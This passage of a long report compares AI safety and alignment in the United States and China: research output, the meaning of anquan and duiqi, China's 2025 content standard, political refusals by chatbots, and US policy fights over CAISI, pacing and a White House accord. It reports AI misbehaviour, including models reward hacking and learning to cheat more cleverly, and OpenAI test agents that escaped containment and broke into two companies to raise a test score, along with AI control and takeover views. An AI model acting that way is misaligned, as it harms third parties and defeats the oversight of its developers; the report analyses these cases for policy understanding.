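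Concordia AI's list of key Chinese safety groups shrank from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in spring 2024, mainly because it had set a much higher bar for inclusion. Concordia AI believed that interest in safety among Chinese groups had grown. One of the 11 was a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States, so the list isn't limited to research done in China.

### Who writes with whom

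American and Chinese output also overlap, because researchers in the two countries write papers together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers, and still held that place in 2022, the last year with complete data. However, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

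China's place at the top partly reflects its size, since a country with more researchers offers more potential partners. The data end before ChatGPT had much effect on research and before governments began holding summits on AI safety. Political rivalry had not stopped scientists from working together on safety by 2022, but the data can't show whether they have continued since.

Professional divisions may separate researchers more than borders do. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers from the safety and ethics traditions and built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them. In this network, 83% of collaborations stayed within one side, compared with about half if people in two groups of similar size had chosen partners at random. 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected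 authors, the share of collaborations within one side rose to 91%.

The divide is probably less sharp than it looks from these numbers. More than half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both traditions in their papers. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. Those two figures are consistent with the overall 83% only if the calculation leaves out the authors with keywords from both traditions or assigns each of them to one side, and either choice makes the field look more divided than it is.

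Still, the split matters for comparing countries, because ETO's definition includes both methods for reducing bias and methods for controlling powerful systems. Two countries could publish the same number of safety papers while their researchers worked on different problems and hardly knew of one another.

### What paper counts miss

Companies never publish a lot of their research as academic papers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety papers in ETO's count, although 76 papers in six years were enough for tenth place. The German engineering firm Robert Bosch is eighth, with 93. OpenAI explained its chatbot's flattery in posts on its website, and companies keep other findings private. If American companies hold back more safety research than Chinese ones, the American lead is larger than the counts show.

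The quality of safety research is hard to measure. Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, not that its method makes any system safer. Concordia AI instead looked at the reputation of senior authors. It found that 8 of its 11 groups had a leader who had been nominated for a major conference award or ranked among the top 2% of scientists in the field by citations. But these honours could be for work unrelated to safety.

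Some papers counted as safety research may have been written for another purpose. A carmaker's supplier needs vision software that works in fog whether or not anyone there worries about AI in general. Bucknall and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots to give answers people like, improves a model's performance as well as its safety. A company could publish on it for purely commercial reasons. One paper Concordia AI counted presents a test of whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony. This is alignment in the sense of conforming to a society's values, but it has little to do with keeping control of a powerful system.

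A country can publish more safety research without offering many careers in it. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, technical safety research in China continues to grow, but graduates who care about AI risk find only a handful of positions outside an underfunded PhD track.

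## Do "safety" and "alignment" mean the same in English and Chinese?

The meanings match only partly. Chinese researchers use *duiqi* (对齐) much as foreign researchers use "alignment". But *anquan* (安全), translated as "safety" or "security", is broader than either English word. Chinese rules on chatbots use it for political content as well as for accidents and attacks. A Chinese company that works on AI *anquan* may be studying deception in models, protecting its servers, or training its chatbot to avoid content that could embarrass the Communist Party.

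### One word for safety and security

English speakers mostly use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. Few other languages make this distinction, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and in AI policy the context often doesn't make clear which is meant. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) explains that *anquan* can refer to extreme risks from powerful AI, to the cybersecurity of models, or to "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of circulation.

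Translators therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security". In April 2025 Chinese regulators issued a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI, which its drafters titled in English "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the American translation, uses "safety" instead, on the grounds that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage. A reader who sees "safety requirements" will probably expect tests for dangerous capabilities, and may be surprised that the list of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power. She would be more likely to expect that item under "security", but less likely to expect the ones on discrimination and medical advice.

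Official translations can also soften a text. In July 2024 a meeting of Communist Party leaders, the Third Plenum, called for what Sheehan translates literally as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Party's own English version has "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a plan to regulate companies. Neither version specifies the dangers. Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, because the clause appears near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and the document deals with AI-generated content in another section. So *anquan* does not always include censorship, and readers have to check what it covers in each text.

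### Alignment, value alignment and control

*Duiqi* literally means lining things up and is the ordinary word for aligning text in a word processor. Chinese writers often add *jiazhi* (价值, "value") to make "value alignment", which is as ambiguous as the English phrase.

*Duiqi* also appears in Chinese discussions of extreme risk. For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for Chinese statements using the term for artificial general intelligence, which led them to two more search terms, *duiqi* and "existential risk".

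A 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, lists *jiazhi duiqi shixiao* among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. The ChinAI newsletter's translation, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, renders the phrase as "value alignment lapses". Chinese engineers use *shixiao* (失效) when a component fails, so "value alignment failure" would be closer and sound more serious.

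"Controllable" can mislead as a translation of *kekong* (可控), because neither word specifies who has control. Chinese leaders have for years called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks the context suggests they mean national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, rather than the technical safety of the systems. The word has the same sense in *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", a stock phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. A reader who knows the alignment literature will probably take "controllable AI" to mean AI that people can correct or switch off. Some newer Chinese texts use the word in roughly that sense. After the Third Plenum, an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for technology to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

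### Three kinds of alignment in Chinese texts

In English, "alignment" can refer to following instructions, conforming to a society's values, or keeping capable systems under human control. All three aims appear in Chinese texts, sometimes in the same document.

Chinese technical papers are the easiest to match with Western work. According to Sheehan, Chinese papers on the alignment and robustness of frontier models often build on research from Western universities. Official standards also include the modest aim of doing what the user wants. Under the 2025 standard, developers should improve how well a model's answers respond to the intent of users' input. The standard lists unhelpful answers as a safety risk in services such as medicine and finance.

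Chinese law backs the aim of making AI conform to society's values. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require that "core socialist values shall be upheld". The official list has twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory may train an uncensored model for its own research.

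In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published guidance for generative AI services that puts warnings about loss of control and rules on content under the same heading, *anquan*. Wasil and Durgin quote its instruction to companies to be cautious with any model able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". They also quote its ban on content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

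### Turning official values into a test

TC260 based the 2025 national standard on that guidance. The standard, in effect since November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, breaches of core socialist values, has eight entries. They include subverting state power, harming the national image and undermining social stability, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other groups are discrimination (nine entries), commercial violations such as copyright infringement (five), violations of people's rights such as defamation (seven), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services (two). Many of these risks would be familiar in any country, but none of the 31 concerns a model that deceives its developers or resists being switched off.

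The standard applies to training as well as to the finished product. A company must sample each data source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. To test the model, the company must write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and update them every month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk.

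The standard's test covers what the model produces before any further processing, so a filter that deletes forbidden answers would not help a company pass. The model itself has to produce acceptable answers, which makes the requirement a form of alignment as well as censorship. The standard suggests fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, as one method. Companies must also have filters, including a list of at least 10,000 keywords that they update weekly.

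A separate test measures refusals, using two more sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set, which covers socialist values and discrimination. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample from the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that avoided all discussion of Chinese politics would fail, because the regulators want it to discuss the political system in an acceptable way.

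CSET (2025) interprets the standards as a response to leaders' worries about output the Party finds objectionable, but questions how closely companies will follow them while rushing to release new models.

### The words around "safety" in official texts

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) tries to measure such differences in meaning with a semantic network, a map of which words appear near each other. It uses official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a 15-word window through each text and recorded which words appeared in it together.

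They scored each pair of words by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which shows how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows containing word x, and P(x, y) is the share containing both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 and "health" in 50. By chance, both words would appear in five windows. If they appear together in 20, the score is 0.35.

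| Texts | Uses of the word for safety | Words most strongly linked to it (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 154 | health (0.52), security (0.32), trustworthy AI (0.27) |
| US | 26 | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34), risk mitigation and auditor (0.23 each) |
| China (*anquan*) | 196 | stability (0.24), evaluation or testing (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang also measured each word's importance in the network by its eigenvector centrality, which counts its links to other words and gives more weight to links with well-connected words. Words for product certification procedures scored highest in the EU, words for fields such as education and employment in the United States, and words for generating and labelling content in China. Guo and Zhang conclude that, under the same name, the EU regulates a product to certify, the United States a system to make reliable, and China a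 service that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. Each use of a word falls into 15 successive windows. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in 15 windows, so the strongest American link seems to rest on a single use of the word, right next to "safety". "Reliability" also appears in 15 windows, probably in the same list. The Chinese link with "stability" seems to rest on about nine uses. The EU's link between "safety" and "health" has much stronger evidence, with 715 shared windows.

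*Anquan* has a degree centrality of 0.286 in the Chinese network, the same as "safety" in the other two networks, although Guo and Zhang describe it as a "super-node" that ties the Chinese network together. Part of the contrast also arises because "safety" and "security" are separate words in the English networks, while *anquan* covers both. A fairer test would merge the two English words first.

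This kind of network can show which topics officials tend to mention together and can point to passages worth reading, but it can't show what officials mean by a word, because "safety requires stability" and "safety does not require stability" would produce the same link. Guo and Zhang take "stability" to mean social order, but the 2025 standard uses it for social order in the list of risks and for backing up data in a section on keeping services running. The word appears only about nine times in the corpus, so someone could simply read every use.

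The results also depend on the choice of texts. A collection with many rules on labelling AI-generated content will have "content" and "labelling" among its central terms. Biden's order no longer describes American policy, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials enforce and that their study covers a short period.

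### Is political control part of the Chinese concept?

Critics of the Chinese approach have more direct evidence in the standard itself. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, notes that violations of socialist values come first in its list of risks. He also found sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write. According to these questions, advocating human rights can threaten state power, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture can undermine national unity.

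In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, which some Western analysts took as a sign of agreement about catastrophic risks. Ten of the 17 had contributed to the standard, so Colville infers that "safety" in the pledge probably also puts the Party's political security first. He adds that freer societies would consider this kind of safety unsafe, because AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion is one of the dangers that safety researchers warn about.

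The overlap between signatories and drafters doesn't settle the question, since a company can help write rules on censorship and also worry about models it cannot control. The same is true of scientists. Colville himself notes that two of the standard's contributors co-wrote a paper on international AI safety with Western researchers. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall that censors China's internet, warned in 2020 that AI systems defending their own survival could become able to fight humans.

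Still, the detailed tests are mostly about content, even though official documents discuss other dangers. The 2024 guidance warns about deception and self-replication, but that warning is missing from the 2025 standard's requirements and list of risks. ChinAI reports a similar narrowing at CAICT, whose safety benchmark covered models' "appeal for power" in April 2024, while its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes growing concern about loss of control in a broader TC260 framework from September 2025. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that Chinese regulators began by protecting existing controls on information and have since turned to companion chatbots and AI agents. The critics are therefore right that official AI safety in China includes political control, but it also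 covers other risks.

Another reply to the critics is that Western alignment also encodes values. Every company that trains a chatbot to be polite or impartial has decided what those words mean. Western governments have also begun to take an interest. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. The proposal targets hidden distortion, while China's rules prescribe which values models should express. But US officials would still have to decide which answers count as distorted, and political parties often disagree about that.

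### Refusing a political question

Both sides' claims can be tested on a single behaviour. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a model called Kimi K3. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC) asked it to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. According to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), the model avoided the questions and suggested another topic, but gave a detailed answer when asked to evaluate Donald Trump.

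Whether Kimi K3 was aligned depends on what "aligned" means. It failed to do what the user asked. It probably did what its developer intended, because Moonshot has to follow Chinese law. It conformed to official values, which most Chinese people may or may not share. The refusal is almost no evidence of whether humans can control the model, since a model that won't discuss 1989 might be easy or impossible to switch off.

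American models refuse political requests too. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created to review its content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for flyers and poems criticising the authorities in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five freer countries. The requests came from Australia and, according to the Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, the models ran mainly on American servers, so the refusals limited speech more than the law required.

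According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests about any country. The Oversight Board leaves open whether companies intended the pattern. It might instead have come from training data or general caution about legal trouble. These results support the claim that Western models carry political assumptions, but not that the two systems are equivalent. An American company can choose to have its model refuse nothing, whereas a company offering a chatbot to the public in China has to meet the standard's quota of refusals.

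Counting refusals also misses answers that follow the official line. When the China Media Project asked about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from DeepSeek and Zhipu gave stock replies about the government's good work. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but added praise for government initiatives. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, the Zhipu model denied that it had happened. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions to four Chinese and five Western models, and the Chinese models refused to answer or distorted their answers far more often, according to a press summary of their research, *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026).

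The China Media Project used DeepSeek's model through an outside provider rather than DeepSeek's own app, so the stock reply probably came from the model's training and not from an app filter. If so, anyone who downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese company may also get its political training, and would have to retrain the model to remove it.

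## Who works on alignment in the United States, and how does Washington treat it?

Companies, nonprofit groups and a few university laboratories do most of the alignment research in the United States, much of it around San Francisco Bay. The federal government plays a small part. Its one centre for testing advanced models gets $10 million a year, and since 2025 officials have described the centre's job in terms of innovation and national security rather than safety. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked Washington to help prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. Two months later President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, but none of the controls addresses the pace of development.

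### From donors to laboratories

In its early years the field depended on a few donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, relied on private donations and wrote mostly about the theory of hypothetical agents. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that used the money for research grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $5.5 million to Stuart Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. A year later it promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

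According to the introduction to the lectures in Paul Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, on which ChatGPT depended. Between 2024 and 2026 he led safety work at the government's AI centre, which he still advises. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit looking for a theoretical method to fall back on if today's methods fail completely. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee, so he advises the government's testers while helping to govern a company whose models they test, an overlap that is hard to avoid in such a small field.

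The companies built their own alignment teams over the same years. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as a stated purpose. OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team within a year, after both of the team's leaders had left.

Some of the nonprofits check the companies' work. METR, which began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Redwood Research studies "AI control", or how to get useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to deceive its users. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have both promoted independent evaluators. But the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that the companies can limit the evaluators'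 access or stop using them.

### Three camps

American researchers disagree about which dangers alignment work should address. Christiano is among those who worry most about loss of control. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even, and that the risk would remain very high even with realistic policies. His argument starts with companies' training methods, which he says produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

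Christiano's main example is an incident OpenAI revealed in July 2026. Agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet, and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main things missing, he says, were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely. A sceptic could reply that these are exactly what would make it a takeover. The incident is better evidence that agents can get past their makers' barriers than that they would want power once outside.

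Other researchers and lawyers care more about harms that people already suffer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that requires discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The same objection applies to some advocates of alignment, who often present their case as one about national survival.

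The third camp regards extreme risk as speculative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Yet Kapoor wants some of the same research as people who fear a takeover. He told the Associated Press that tests of AI agents used to measure only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who doesn't examine every step could miss a serious mistake, and someone worried about deception would want those steps examined too.

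### An institute that lost "safety" from its name

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The institute had no power to regulate, and companies shared information with it voluntarily. According to NIST, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models before release.

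Trump's officials kept the institute but changed how they described it. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that in May 2025 they were planning a name that still included "safety", and that a draft announcement gave the body largely the same duties as before. On 3 June they announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that censorship and regulation had for too long been passed off as national security. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a week earlier he had said people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", but also that "we're not going to regulate it".

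The centre is instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats this instruction almost word for word under the centre's current name. The centre is also supposed to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. The list doesn't include alignment or loss of control. Since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, it is harder to argue that the word "demonstrable" rules out loss of control altogether, as it might have seemed to in 2025.

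MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, presents the change as a new name for the same core mission. The centre's work partly supports this. Its staff have written about models that cheat on tests, a standard alignment problem, and about how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. They have also continued to work with the British institute. But several of the centre's published evaluations are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so they serve the competition with China as well as safety.

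In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. The centre still publishes some material, including the guidance on incidents, which came out under its newest name. But that guidance tells developers what to do and does not show the public how particular models behave, as the missing reports would have.

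In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November, former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money.

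The centre's $10 million is about an eighth of what the British institute gets. In a single day, the Commerce Department announced letters of intent for $874 million in incentives to chip companies, 87 times the centre's annual allocation, although Congress had set that money aside for chips. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Without such a law, the next commerce secretary could abolish the centre, just as Lutnick was able to rename it.

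### The dispute over pacing

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary, so someone could sign the letter without thinking that development should slow yet.

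This helps to explain why companies supported the letter. In its endorsement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI says that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Altman discussed the necessary tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence", so that a few companies and governments could not control the future. Broad access protects people against the monopoly he feared, but not against what the signatories feared, a system that nobody can control.

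Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its title why the companies want the government involved. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. If one slows down, the other gains by racing ahead, and if one races, the other loses even more by slowing down. So both race, unless each can check what the other is doing and someone can punish cheating. The letter asked for tools because promises alone would not solve this problem.

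Amodei had already proposed federal rules in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wanted developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop them from choosing the most lenient. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori objected that these rules would not prevent a catastrophe. He works for ControlAI, which campaigns to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its release. If a model can escape while its makers are still testing it, as happened a month later, rules that apply only at release come too late. But regulators could at least learn from the reports Anthropic proposed what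 was happening inside a company before release.

On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

Amodei also wrote that how far democracies can slow down depends on the lead American companies have over "authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. If the lead were eight months, American companies could together delay by at most eight months. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. According to Qian, nobody had a clear answer, and in practice the answer seemed to be that a larger lead is always better. She warns that "get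 ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against slowing down. One way to extend the lead is also to let AI speed up American AI research, but the signatories of the letter want to be able to slow that process.

Christiano thinks the United States should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Even people who fear loss of control disagree about whether to start slowing down now or only build the ability to do so.

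### The President's answer

Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump rejected guardrails, saying the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But public alarm was growing, partly because an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about AI's dangers. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

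In the one-page accord, each company promises internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which commits companies to monitoring the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and calls for processes to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". Alignment here means doing what the designers want. The President signed this promise about alignment even though his administration had removed "safety" from its institute's name.

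The accord is a weak promise. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests, which Anthropic's proposal in June was meant to prevent. The signatories do accept that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

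On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but under the order officials may also use the term for a chatbot on a government website. Anyone comparing American policy with other countries' will now have to check which meaning a text uses, much as they must with *anquan* in Chinese.

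### Since October

The Associated Press reports in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is supposed to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February 2027. Trump announced it as a way to keep America in the lead.

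The accord now also has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether its models are aligned, especially if the auditors' reports go only to the board.

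Binding AI rules have a better chance in Congress than they did before the November elections, but still not a good one. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* by Wiblin, a podcast host who wants a slowdown. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would require up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

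Some Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pushed for action on AI. Wiblin also cites polling in which four in five Americans, and nearly the same share of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This support is for rules in general and may shrink once a particular bill has drawbacks and opponents. He expects more from measures both parties already support, such as protecting models from theft, and from adding money for the government's testing centre to budget bills that a president would find hard to veto.

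### How national security professionals weigh the risk

In early 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, declaring the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their employers to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about who decides how the military uses AI, not whether anyone can control it. Still, it showed other companies that they can lose government business over safeguards.

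National security professionals are more worried in private than such actions suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included current and former officials, military officers and technical experts, and 47% had worked in the Defense Department. A third expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Two-fifths saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people by 2050.

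The institute also asked respondents how large a risk of catastrophe they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit, which means they think the country is already taking as much risk as its lead justifies, or more. The figure doesn't measure how afraid they are, because it compares each person's estimate with that person's own limit. An official who estimates the risk at 2% and would accept 1% would be among the 61%, while one who estimates it at 10% and would accept 20% would not, although the second thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely.

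Their other answers help explain why this hasn't turned into pressure for a slowdown. The threat they most often ranked among their top three was adversaries misusing AI (72%), and someone who fears that most has a reason to want America to stay ahead. Regulation was more popular. Of the 42 respondents who answered the detailed cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory rules, but they split over whether these should be federal, industry-specific or a mixture. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) notes that the agreement it found in anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for regulation.

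The respondents are not typical of the national security establishment. Nearly all (93%) had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the survey. However, the survey closed six days before OpenAI revealed what its agents had done. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure that the recent incidents would have influenced the results.

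## Who works on alignment in China, and on what?

Universities and state-backed laboratories publish most of China's alignment research, and very few of them exist mainly to study safety. Their researchers work on many of the same topics as American researchers. They test whether AI agents will copy themselves or deceive people, look for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it is a network of existing organisations and appears to have no staff or budget of its own.

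### Who does the research

Safety is the main work of only two of these organisations.

| Organisation | What it does | Is safety its main work? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Builds and tests models, applies AI to science | No, but it has a dedicated safety programme |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Trains models, runs a major conference | No |
| Tsinghua University | Technical research, policy advice, training of AI specialists | No, though several groups publish on safety |
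| Peking University | Research on many AI topics | No, though alignment is a speciality of one group |
| Fudan University's language-processing group | Research on language models | No |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Automation | General AI research | No |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Risk research and model tests | Yes |
| Concordia AI | Reports, risk monitoring, international meetings | Yes |

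According to ChinaTalk, the Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest among the large state-backed institutions to specialising in safety. It accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research. It also builds the InternLM models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this experience makes the lab better at testing models, because its staff know how to examine a model's internal activity and the versions saved during training.

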